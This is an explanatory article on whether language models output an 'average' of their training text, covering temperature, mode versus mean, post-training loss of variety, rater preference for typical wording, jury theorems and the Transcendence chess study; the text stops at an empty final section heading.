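# Language models as averaging machines: where averaging helps and where it fails to meet high-stakes needs

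## What does it mean to call a language model an averaging machine?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, fix software, look up the law and ask about symptoms. Since about 2023, some writers have described language models as averaging machines. On this view, a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing produces something near the middle of it. That works well for ordinary tasks, but badly for those that require exceptional skill or where a single mistake can ruin someone. The description is vague about what gets averaged, so this section starts with how developers make a model and how the model produces a reply.

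### From training text to a reply

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect text from across the internet, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed it through a neural network. The network is a large stack of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50 per cent and about 4.6 for 1 per cent. After enough repetitions, the network's probabilities roughly match the proportions in which people continue a given passage. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions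 about large language models*, calls the outcome an approximation to "the conditional distribution of language given context". "Conditional" means that the probabilities depend on the words of the prompt, so the same question produces different probabilities in a cardiologist's vocabulary than in a worried parent's.

Predicting the next word takes only shallow skill for many words, but some require more. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution. To predict the digits reliably, the network needs something equivalent to the procedure for long multiplication, because it can't get 9,716 by blending the answers to other problems.

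To produce a reply, software draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The patient complained of a sore", and the network gives "throat" 60 per cent, "back" 30 and "knee" 10. At a temperature of 1, the software draws in those proportions. At any other temperature *T*, it first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one, so at 0.5 "throat" gets 78 per cent, "back" 20 and "knee" 2. Close to zero, it picks "throat" almost every time. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. These adjustments are made outside the network, so the same weights can produce stock phrases or very odd ones depending on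 the settings.

After pretraining, a model continues documents. It can serve as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of a helpful conversation, because a helpful reply is then the most likely continuation. To make a better assistant, companies adjust the weights again in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods, in which developers train the model on chosen examples, reward answers that people prefer, or reward answers that pass an objective check, as in mathematics and programming. According to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, when the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

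The phrase "the average of what people have written", so far as it is true, fits a model at the end of pretraining much better than it fits the products that people used in 2026. Pretraining rewards matching what people wrote, including their common errors, while later training that checks mathematical answers gives no credit for an answer being common.

### Where the phrase comes from

An early version of the comparison, in the artist Hito Steyerl's *Mean Images* (2023), was about image generators. Steyerl wrote that their output tends to "converge around the average, the median", and likened it to the composite portraits that Francis Galton made in the 1880s by layering photographs of many faces. A Galton composite is a point-by-point average, but Steyerl noticed that the generators also drift towards extremes, such as impossibly thin bodies, which averaging real bodies would not produce.

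The popular wording comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who wrote in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art" (The New Yorker, August 2024) that language models "take an average of the choices that other writers have made". Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel “average”* starts from that line. Chiang's larger argument was about effort. In a December interview, Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), he described the premise of generative AI as a high-quality result for very little effort by the user. But a story involves a great many choices, and someone who types a short prompt makes few of them. The model has to supply the rest, either from the average or by imitating existing work.

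Erik Hoel's reply in The Intrinsic Perspective, *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either*, mostly disputes Chiang's comparison with people rather than his description of the machine. Hoel argued that nearly all human work is a remix too and that the best artists are ahead by a thin margin, much as Roger Federer won only 54 per cent of the points in a career that many regard as the greatest in tennis. Hoel still thought the margin was real and that models had not reached it in 2024, so he saw a smaller gap between people and models than Chiang did.

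In a November 2024 post reproduced by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a different average. He advised people to think of a question to a model as "asking the average data labeler" on the internet. Data labelers write and grade example answers for post-training, so Karpathy's average covers those workers rather than everybody who has published, as Chiang's does.

Popular versions of the claim go further, but their arguments are weaker. *Large Language Models Are Designed to Be Average*, a blog post from the software company Atomic Object, calls mediocrity "mathematically inevitable" because training minimises the average error. But a low average error does not make each answer average. A student with a low average error on a long exam has answered most of the questions correctly, including hard ones. Still Water's post argues that models literally average, because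 they add up the positions of words in a mathematical space and a weighted sum is an average. Current models do compute weighted sums internally, but those sums combine parts of the prompt, not the opinions of different writers.

### McBride's "center of gravity"

The fullest academic statement comes from Russ McBride, a management scholar at the University of California, Merced. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) aims to tell business strategists which tasks they can hand to a language model. McBride argues that a small number of words and ideas account for most of any large body of text, and that training weights these frequent patterns heavily. When the model answers a prompt, most of the probability falls on continuations that follow these patterns, and the sampling software rarely picks anything else. The reply therefore expresses the "center of gravity" of whatever field the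 prompt has called up.

McBride regards this as a great strength for much of what organisations do. Summarising a literature, applying a standard framework to a firm, combining reports from several departments and suggesting a loyalty scheme for a maker of fitness equipment all depend on well-documented knowledge. Analogy and routine mathematics are harder, causal reasoning and long-range planning are harder still, and the hardest task is to find a true idea that contradicts several things everyone believes. McBride's main example is the first iPhone. In 2006 the industry agreed that a phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a stripped-down operating system, a plastic screen and, if it was expensive, a third-generation data connection. Apple went against all five assumptions. McBride thinks a model drawing only on the text available in 2006 would have proposed a better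 BlackBerry.

McBride concludes from this that language models "in their current architecture, will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". Results in mathematics later that year went against this forecast. McBride anticipates the objection that a user could tell the model to reject the conventional wisdom, and replies that the user would first have to know which piece of it to reject, and that knowing this is most of the breakthrough.

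By McBride's own account, calling a language model an averaging machine has very little to do with averaging in the strict sense. *Mean Articulation Machines* calls its title a "less accurate" shorthand for "high-frequency-biased text pattern redeployment machines". It uses "mean" in a "loose metaphorical sense" and grants that models clearly do not output the simple mean of their training data. In one example, 90 per cent of the training text credits *Hamlet* to Shakespeare and 10 per cent to Marlowe. By default the model will almost always answer "Shakespeare", which McBride describes as averaging towards the statistical centre. Mathematically, though, the most common answer is different from an average, and the model has not blended the two answers. How often it gives the most common answer depends on the temperature. If its probabilities follow the text, it answers "Marlowe" once in ten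 replies at a temperature of 1, about once in eighty at 0.5, and never at zero.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that text rare in the training data is also improbable as output. Sampling depends on the probability of a continuation given the prompt, and a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data can still be the most likely continuation of the right question. The answer to a new multiplication problem is one example. The iPhone story can't settle the matter either, because it is a thought experiment about a model that nobody built.

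Lin lists "regress to the mean" among six common misconceptions about language models, but agrees with McBride that a model's distribution contains rare patterns as well as common ones. McBride holds that the way models generate text makes the rare ones practically impossible to reach. Lin attributes bland output mainly to product choices, such as low temperature, post-training that favours generic phrasing, and the uniform instructions that companies give their assistants. Lin also points to systems that reach unusual results by pairing a model with a search procedure and an automatic checker. If Lin is right, developers can change much of what people call averaging.

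### Three things people mean by "the tail"

Writers who call language models average usually add that the models fail "in the tail". In statistics, a tail is the thin end of a distribution, where few cases lie. The term is ambiguous here because a model's work involves several distributions, and the literature calls the thin end of each one a tail.

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a written advice tool, and 1,000 people use it on a typical day. Of these, 980 have common complaints such as colds, sprains and rashes, and 20 have something unusual. If the tool gives sound advice on 97 per cent of the common complaints and half of the unusual ones, its overall score is 96 per cent. The 20 unusual complaints are the **rare cases**, and they barely affect the score. Perfect advice on all of them would raise it by only one percentage point. These cases are the "tail" in *Long-Tail Knowledge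 in Large Language Models* (2026), which gives the example of an imaging system that has high overall accuracy but keeps missing a rare and aggressive cancer.

**Worst errors** are the few mistakes that could kill, such as telling a man with crushing chest pain to take an antacid and go to bed. Most of the tool's mistakes do little harm, such as sending someone with a cold to the doctor for nothing. Chest pain and heart attacks are both common, so a worst error can be a rare reply to a common case. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses "tail" in this sense, and points out that if one reply in a million is harmful, a model that answers a million queries a day produces on average one harmful reply every day.

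**Top performance** concerns whether the tool can do what only the best human experts can. For example, some patients have seen half a dozen specialists without getting a diagnosis, and perhaps one physician in the country would recognise what is wrong. McBride's "long tail" of unlikely and original ideas belongs in this category.

A tool can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. A tool that refers everything except colds and sprains to a nurse will make hardly any dangerous errors, but it won't help a patient with a rare disease. Another might match the country's best diagnosticians on baffling cases but misplace a decimal point in an insulin dose once in ten thousand conversations. The rarity of a condition also doesn't determine how hard it is to handle. A rare disease with a distinctive blood test may need only someone who knows about the test, while excellent doctors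 can fail to resolve ordinary back pain.

### Why the worst day can count for more than the average one

Whether the best or worst results matter more depends on how the gains and losses are distributed. In investing, one huge success can pay for dozens of failures. McBride cites 2022 research by Ivo Blohm and colleagues in which algorithms matched or beat angel investors (people who put their own money into young companies) on average judgements but missed the extreme winners. Missing those winners is a serious failing for an investor. Novelists and scientists are in much the same position, since readers forget the weak books.

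In medicine, some mistakes usually do far more harm than others, so a more accurate tool can be more harmful. In an invented example, a needless appointment counts as one unit of harm and a preventable death as 1,000, and two tools are each used on 1,000 patients. The cautious tool makes 50 mistakes, all needless appointments, which add up to 50 units of harm. The other makes only ten, but two are deaths and eight are needless appointments, which add up to 2,008 units. The second tool is 99 per cent accurate, compared with 95 per cent for the first, but does about forty times the harm. The weight given to a death is a moral judgement, but the more accurate tool does more harm at any weight above 21.

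A doctor's good results with other patients don't make up for the harm to the patient who got a bad one. Each patient gets one piece of advice, and often can't check it or undo its consequences. For the same reason, a medical board investigating a fatal error doesn't drop the case because the doctor's other 4,000 patients did well, and a lawyer who misses a filing deadline can't offset it with the deadlines met. But avoiding dangerous advice isn't enough, because a tool that refuses every question would do that, and some of the people it turns away will come to harm for lack of advice. Doctors and nurses also make serious errors, so a tool's worst errors should be compared with the worst errors of whatever care the patient would otherwise have had.

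## Does a language model really output an average?

Pretraining teaches a language model how often people give each answer, without blending the answers into an average. The result is a mixture, which differs from the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) and the mode (the most common answer). Writers who call language models averaging machines often treat the three as interchangeable, but an invented medical example shows how much they can differ.

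### Two doses and no average

Suppose 60 per cent of the sources in the training text recommend 5 mg of a drug and 40 per cent recommend 10 mg. The mean recommendation is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 mg, which no source recommends.

Some statistical programs would output 7 mg. One example is a program that must output a single number and is given a penalty equal to the square of its error. If it always outputs 5 mg, it is off by 5 in 40 per cent of cases, for an average penalty of 10. The average penalty is 15 if it always outputs 10 mg, and only 6 if it always outputs 7 mg. The idea that training to reduce error must produce averages probably comes from programs like this one.

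Pretraining uses the logarithmic penalty instead, and the average of that penalty is the cross-entropy. If the model gives 5 mg a probability of *q* and 10 mg the remaining 1 − *q*, the cross-entropy is −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*). It is lowest where 0.6/*q* = 0.4/(1 − *q*), which means *q* = 0.6, the same proportion as in the sources. The cross-entropy there is 0.67, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.98 for a 90–10 split. If the model put all the probability on 7 mg, the cross-entropy would be infinite, because both of the doses in the text would have zero probability.

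At a temperature of 1, the model answers "5 mg" in about six replies out of ten and "10 mg" in the other four. Real sources also contain phrases such as "5 to 10 mg" or "the evidence is mixed", so the mixture includes those answers too, each with its own probability.

Lowering the temperature shifts the odds between the two doses. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities to get 0.36 and 0.16, then rescales them to 69 and 31 per cent. At 0.1 the split is 98 to 2, and close to zero almost all the probability is on 5 mg. That dose is the mode, and no temperature setting changes it to the average, 7 mg. In *The Impossible Backhand*, a blog post on the limits of AI quality, Dubach (2026) states that "Probable, by definition, means average", but here the most probable dose and the average differ.

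A low temperature works like a majority vote among the sources, which helps only when the majority is right. *Transcendence* (2024) illustrates the effect with a toy example. If a model at a temperature of 1 answers 5 mg in 60 per cent of replies and 10 mg in the other 40 per cent, lowering the temperature to zero makes it answer 5 mg every time. The share of correct replies then rises from 60 per cent to 100 if the right dose is 5 mg, but falls from 40 per cent to zero if it is 10 mg.

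Real training never quite reaches the lowest possible penalty, so a real model's proportions will be somewhat off. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, proved a limit on how far off its variety can be. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. That chance is 52 per cent (0.36 + 0.16) for the sources in the example and 100 per cent for a model that always answers "5 mg". The gap between the model's figure and the sources' figure is at most the square root of the model's excess cross-entropy, the amount by which its penalty exceeds the minimum. If the penalty is within 0.01 of the minimum, the gap is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points, so the model's answers match at most 62 per cent of the time.

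The theorem is about how the model compares with its sources, not whether the sources are right. If only one of the two doses is correct, a model that reproduces the 60–40 split exactly gives the wrong dose in at least 40 per cent of its replies.

### How the prompt changes the mixture

The 60–40 split covers every source at once, whereas a model always answers some particular prompt. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) combines the two ideas in one formula:

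f̄(y | x) = Σᵢ g(i | x) · fᵢ(y | x)

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that writer *i* answers prompt *x* with *y*, and g(i | x) is the probability that prompt *x* comes from writer *i*. The formula is therefore an average of the writers' probabilities, with weights that depend on the wording of the prompt.

Suppose specialists wrote 20 per cent of the sources on the drug, and 80 per cent of specialists recommend 10 mg, compared with 30 per cent of other writers. That gives the original 40 per cent overall. If a user describes the case in technical terms, and 90 per cent of texts with that wording come from specialists, the probability of 10 mg rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75 per cent. The minority answer to the general question has become the most likely one without any retraining, and the model would give it even at a temperature of zero.

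A prompt can also override a very common pattern. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) give the example of the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". In ordinary text, "8 + 3 =" is almost always followed by 11, but a model continues with 12 because the examples add one to each sum. The three researchers argue that the prompt directs the model to the relevant part of its training, and that the model makes things up when the prompt fails to do this or the training didn't include the relevant material.

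Wording is evidence of who is likely to be writing, which is only loosely connected to who is right. If the specialists' advice is out of date, or if sellers of quack remedies have picked up the specialists' vocabulary, a technical prompt will draw on that material too. Patients are less likely than doctors to know the words that would get the specialists' answer.

### Best guesses do bunch towards the middle

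Researchers have nevertheless found that models' outputs vary less than human data. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in a long-running American survey. When the prompt gave only age, race and gender, the predictions were much less spread out than the real incomes. Adding each person's occupation restored some of the spread, as did adding their income in five earlier years, but the predictions still leaned towards the middle.

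Xie and Xie ran a similar test on text, using 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers. ChatGPT wrote new abstracts from the subject alone, the title, or a summary, and it also polished the full originals. The new abstracts resembled one another more than the originals did, and only the polished ones came close to the originals' variety. This is a weak kind of recovery, because the human authors had already supplied the variety in the text that ChatGPT polished.

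They call the loss inevitable, partly because a model with a finite number of parameters can't represent endlessly varied people. The income result has a simpler explanation. Suppose half of a group earns $30,000 and half earns $70,000. If nothing tells the people apart, guessing $50,000 for everyone gives the smallest average squared error, and the guesses have no spread. If the prompt adds a detail that separates the two halves, the best guesses become $30,000 and $70,000, and the full spread returns. In general, the variance of an outcome is the variance between group averages plus the average variance within groups. Guessing each group's average keeps only the variance between groups.

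A language model's answer does tend towards the mean when someone asks for its best guess at an uncertain number. This comes from asking for a best guess, and it happens with other forecasting methods too. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six 2026 models the survey profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories and asked how satisfied each person would most likely say they were with life, from 1 to 10. Within income groups, the people's answers had an average standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.17. For the models' answers, the figure ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna (60 per cent lower) to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (24 per cent lower). Two ordinary regression methods, which Powdthavee trained on real answers from the same survey, also understated the spread.

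All six models still showed the greatest relative spread among the poorest people, as in the human data. They therefore reproduced where people differ most, but understated how much. Comparisons between the models are less reliable because Powdthavee took one answer per profile and the providers' default settings may differ.

None of this makes the guesses less accurate person by person. In the two-income example, guessing $50,000 for everyone produces half the average squared error of drawing an income at random from the real distribution. But the bunched guesses are worse for other purposes, such as estimating how many people are poor, because nobody with an income of $50,000 would be counted as poor. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, found a related problem across seven social-science datasets. Models reduced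 varied populations to a few simplified types when the prompts contained little information about each person.

### What post-training does to variety

The best-guess explanation doesn't account for a model giving the same answer every time when asked for a mix of answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30. Over 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they forbade 42, it gave 37 in about half.

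Raising the temperature does little to reverse a collapse this large. On some of the tests, the most likely answer was over a million times as probable as the runner-up. Restoring a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting OpenAI allowed was 2.

Most of this narrowing comes after pretraining. Jang and colleagues compared three post-trained models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to their pretrained versions. They scored how far the answers fell from the requested proportions, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The pretrained versions averaged about 0.2, so they weren't reliable either, but the post-trained ones scored 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. OLMo 2's developers released a copy of the model from every stage of training, and its score rose at each stage, from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.44 at the end. More training doesn't have this effect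 by itself. A version of one of the three models with much more pretraining, a lot of it on code, matched the requested proportions slightly better than the original.

The model retains information about proportions. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down the distribution in a single reply, its answer was nearly exact. On 100 real opinion-poll questions, asking directly for the spread of public opinion gave results about twice as close to the polls as having the model play 100 different respondents. For the drug, this suggests that a doctor who asks for the dose might get "5 mg" every time, with no sign that 40 per cent of the sources disagree. Asking how the sources divide might reveal the disagreement, but even an accurate reply would show only what share of the sources recommend each dose.

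Models lose variety at different stages of post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two models from the same pretrained starting point, one that reasons at length before answering and one that replies directly. In the first step, where a model learns to imitate chosen example answers, the reasoning model lost an average of 62 per cent of its original variety across 15 tasks, and the direct model lost 38 per cent. The direct model lost more in the next step, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers.

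Less variety can accompany higher accuracy. After the first step, the reasoning model kept 36 per cent of its original variety on school arithmetic problems, where it was 92 per cent accurate, and 54 per cent on harder geometry problems, where it was 50 per cent accurate. The two sets of problems differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that losing variety made the model more accurate. But when a question has one right answer, a model that always finds it will have little variety in its answers.

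Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers separating the user's words from the assistant's also make stories and other open-ended replies more alike, even at high temperatures.

### Raters prefer familiar text

One cause of the narrowing is the taste of the people who rate answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this with a public dataset in which raters had scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. To measure how typical each response was, they calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, assigned to its wording. They then tested whether typicality predicted which response raters had found more helpful.

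Typicality did make a response more likely to be preferred, with an estimated weight of 0.57, or 0.65 when typicality was measured with a different pretrained model. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other won about 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Four other datasets also showed a preference for more typical text, at 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, although in one of them the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

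Dubach has since cited the figure of 0.57 without its context, as the weight that models' reward functions put on typicality. He concludes that developers are training models to sound typical "rather than merely correct or good". Zhang and colleagues estimated the figure from raters' choices in one dataset, and didn't measure it inside any commercial product. It doesn't mean that 57 per cent of a rating depends on familiarity. Familiar wording may also be easier to read, in which case raters' preference for it is partly reasonable.

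To show how a mild preference could have a large effect, Zhang and colleagues worked out what happens when developers train a model on such ratings. The standard method rewards the model for answers that raters like and penalises it for straying from its pretrained probabilities. If α is the weight on typicality and β the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

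where π_ref is the pretrained distribution and r_true is the real quality of the answer. Any positive α makes γ greater than one. Among answers of equal quality, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α equals β, for example, γ is 2, and the 60–40 split between the doses becomes 69–31, just as at a temperature of 0.5. The difference is that the change is now in the network's weights, so it remains when the user leaves the temperature at 1.

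The quality term can outweigh the preference for familiar answers. Suppose the raters know that 10 mg is the right dose and their approval adds 2 to r_true/β for that answer. Its share then rises to about 77 per cent, although most of the sources recommend 5 mg. Typicality has the most influence when raters think the answers are equally good, which is common with jokes and stories. It could also matter in medicine if the raters can't tell which dose is right. But the 6,874 pairs were equal in correctness by design, so the result can't show that the preference makes models less accurate.

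Preference training explains only part of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues followed one family of models through its training on a poetry task. The variety score fell from 45 per cent for the pretrained model to 21 per cent after it was trained to imitate example answers, and then to 11 per cent after training on preferences. About 70 per cent of the loss came before the preference stage.

### Getting variety back

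Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. A model that keeps giving the same joke when asked for one can still produce a varied list, because the same joke repeated five times would be an unlikely reply to that request. In one variant, the user asks only for answers with probabilities below 10 per cent.

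In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompts, with larger gains for more capable models. On the poetry task, it kept about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety, compared with a quarter for ordinary prompts. On questions such as "Name a US state", it produced more of the possible answers, and nearly all the answers it gave were correct. Each of those questions had at least 20 right answers, though, so the test shows that variety needn't add errors when many answers are acceptable. It didn't test whether a model will choose better when only one answer is acceptable.

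Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, but the probabilities may not be what makes the answers more varied. Human judges rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a plain list, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

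Further training can also restore variety, which suggests that the loss is not inevitable. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small post-trained models on questions from three large opinion surveys. Before further training, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people from the same demographic group did. After training on roughly 3,000 human answers or more, all four were typically within 10 per cent of the human figure on every survey. With only a little training, the model that began closest to the human level became much more repetitive, but it recovered with more. On programming problems, two of the models began with more variety than human programmers, and training reduced it towards the human level.

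Matching the spread of human answers is still a poor guide to whether a model's predictions are right. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They found only a weak correlation between how lifelike the simulated answers were and how accurately those answers predicted the effect of the treatments. Choosing models and prompts for their realism sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate.

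## When does pooling many people's answers beat the best of them?

At a low temperature, a language model gives the most common answer among its sources, much as a committee does when it votes. A vote can be either more reliable or less reliable than any single voter. Suppose a patient asks five doctors whether a lump needs surgery, and each doctor is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly three are right is 31 per cent (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²). The chance is 36 per cent for exactly four and 17 per cent for all five, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each doctor is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time, and the patient would do better to ask one doctor.

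Adding doctors makes both results more extreme. With 101 of them, a majority is almost certain to be right in the first case and has about a 2 per cent chance of being right in the second. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general theorem in 1785. It covers questions with two possible answers and assumes that every voter is right more than half the time. It also assumes that voters' errors are independent, and this is the assumption that most often fails.

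### Voters who make the same mistakes

Doctors who have never met can still make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred scan or learned from the same textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't make their errors independent, because shared evidence and ways of thinking bias them all in the same direction.

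Suppose each doctor is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but one case in five comes with a misleading scan. Each doctor is right in only 10 per cent of those cases and in 85 per cent of the others. A majority of five doctors is then right in under 1 per cent of the misleading cases and 97 per cent of the others, or 78 per cent overall. Adding more doctors can't raise this above 80 per cent, the share of cases without a misleading scan.

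The vote still beats a single doctor on average, but it does worse when the scan is misleading. In those cases, the patient's chance of good advice falls from one in ten with a single doctor to less than one in a hundred with a vote of five. If the misleading cases are also the dangerous ones, pooling can raise overall accuracy and still do more harm.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much correlation reduces the benefit of pooling. If the errors of *N* voters have an average correlation of ρ, their votes count as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts by AI systems at competition mathematics. In its example, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, even a million attempts would count as only 3.3.

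### Voters of unequal skill

For a group, beating its average member is easier than beating its best one. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of a group with two members who are right 90 per cent of the time and three who are right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a simple majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time, so the group would do better to let one of the two more accurate members decide alone.

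The group would do better still with a weighted vote, which is right 92.7 per cent of the time. The ideal weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is proportional to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so each expert counts for about five times as much as each of the others. The experts decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. But weaker members don't always improve the result. In a group of three with accuracies of 55, 60 and 70 per cent, the best rule is to follow the strongest member. If the weakest member improves to 65 per cent, a simple majority becomes the best rule.

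Real doctors show the same pattern. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study in which Ralf Kurvers and colleagues combined more than 20,000 judgements by over 140 doctors on possible breast and skin cancers. The combined judgement beat the best doctor in the group only when the doctors were about equally accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, the best doctor did better alone.

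Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) had a more encouraging result in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*. They merged physicians' lists of possible diagnoses for online practice cases into one ranked list. Accuracy rose from 62.5 per cent for individuals to 75.1 for pairs and 85.6 for groups of nine, according to Harvard University. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists in the specialists' own fields. The two studies are compatible because Kurvers compared each group with its best member, who is harder to beat than a typical individual or specialist. A ranked list can also keep a minority's diagnosis that a majority vote would discard.

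In pretraining, a group of writers counts for more when it writes more, whether or not it is right, so a language model doesn't start out with accuracy weights like Shapley and Grofman's.

### A model that outperforms its sources

*Transcendence*, by Edwin Zhang and seven co-authors, is the main theoretical work on whether a model can outperform the people it imitates. It defines a model as "transcending" its sources if the model's average score on a set of questions is higher than that of the best single expert who supplied its training data.

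Their first result is that plain imitation can't do this when every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model behaves as if it picked an expert at random for each question and answered as that expert would. Its expected score is therefore the mean of the experts' scores:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

where *k* is the number of experts and R(fᵢ) is the average score of expert *i*. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60. In this setting the model's performance really is an average.

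At a low temperature, a model can be right more often than any of the people it learned from. Imagine two doctors who each recognise a certain illness 40 per cent of the time. The first otherwise mistakes it for gout, and the second otherwise mistakes it for an infection. If they write equally often, 40 per cent of the diagnoses in their texts are correct, 30 per cent are gout and 30 per cent are infection. A model trained on these texts is right 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, the same as each doctor. Close to zero, it almost always gives the most common diagnosis in the combined texts, which is the correct one, although neither doctor's most frequent answer is correct.

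Zhang's team proved that a model sampled at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert exactly when always choosing the most probable answer does. They proved that this happens with a single expert who is usually right and otherwise answers at random, and with a group of experts who each know one subject perfectly and guess at random on the others. In both cases the wrong answers are spread evenly, so no wrong answer becomes the most probable one. The proofs also assume unlimited training data and a model that can match it exactly.

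### The chess experiment

The team tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They trained small language models on game records from a collection of about a billion games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. The models predicted the record of a game one character at a time, without a board or a list of rules. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

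At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage can expect about 95 per cent of the points, so the model trained on players up to 1000 was far better than any of those players. Both models beat the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players.

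To find out where the improvement came from, the team had the 1000 model play 100 games against Stockfish's lowest level. For each position, they compared the model's move at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised that chance by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

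The reason is that in many positions several moves are about equally good, but in a few, one move saves the game and the others lose it. In one position from the paper, Black loses heavily unless a rook moves to a particular square, and the model settles on that move as the temperature falls. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, but they don't all blunder in the same way, so a model that follows the most common choice avoids many of the blunders. The 1000 model therefore improved mainly by making fewer serious mistakes. The researchers say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

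They attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of variety in its data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500. A player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 also lacks some of the knowledge of a player rated 2000. This explanation is plausible, but three datasets can't establish it. The other two models also stopped at about 1500, so a small model playing without a board may have trouble getting much further, whatever its data.

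An older program gives the main finding some independent support. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks each trained on players of similar strength. Maia plays the move it considers most likely for a human, without looking ahead, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version trained on players rated around 1100 was itself rated 1487 in fast games on Lichess. That rating depends on who chose to play against it, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

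### Scattered errors and specialist writers

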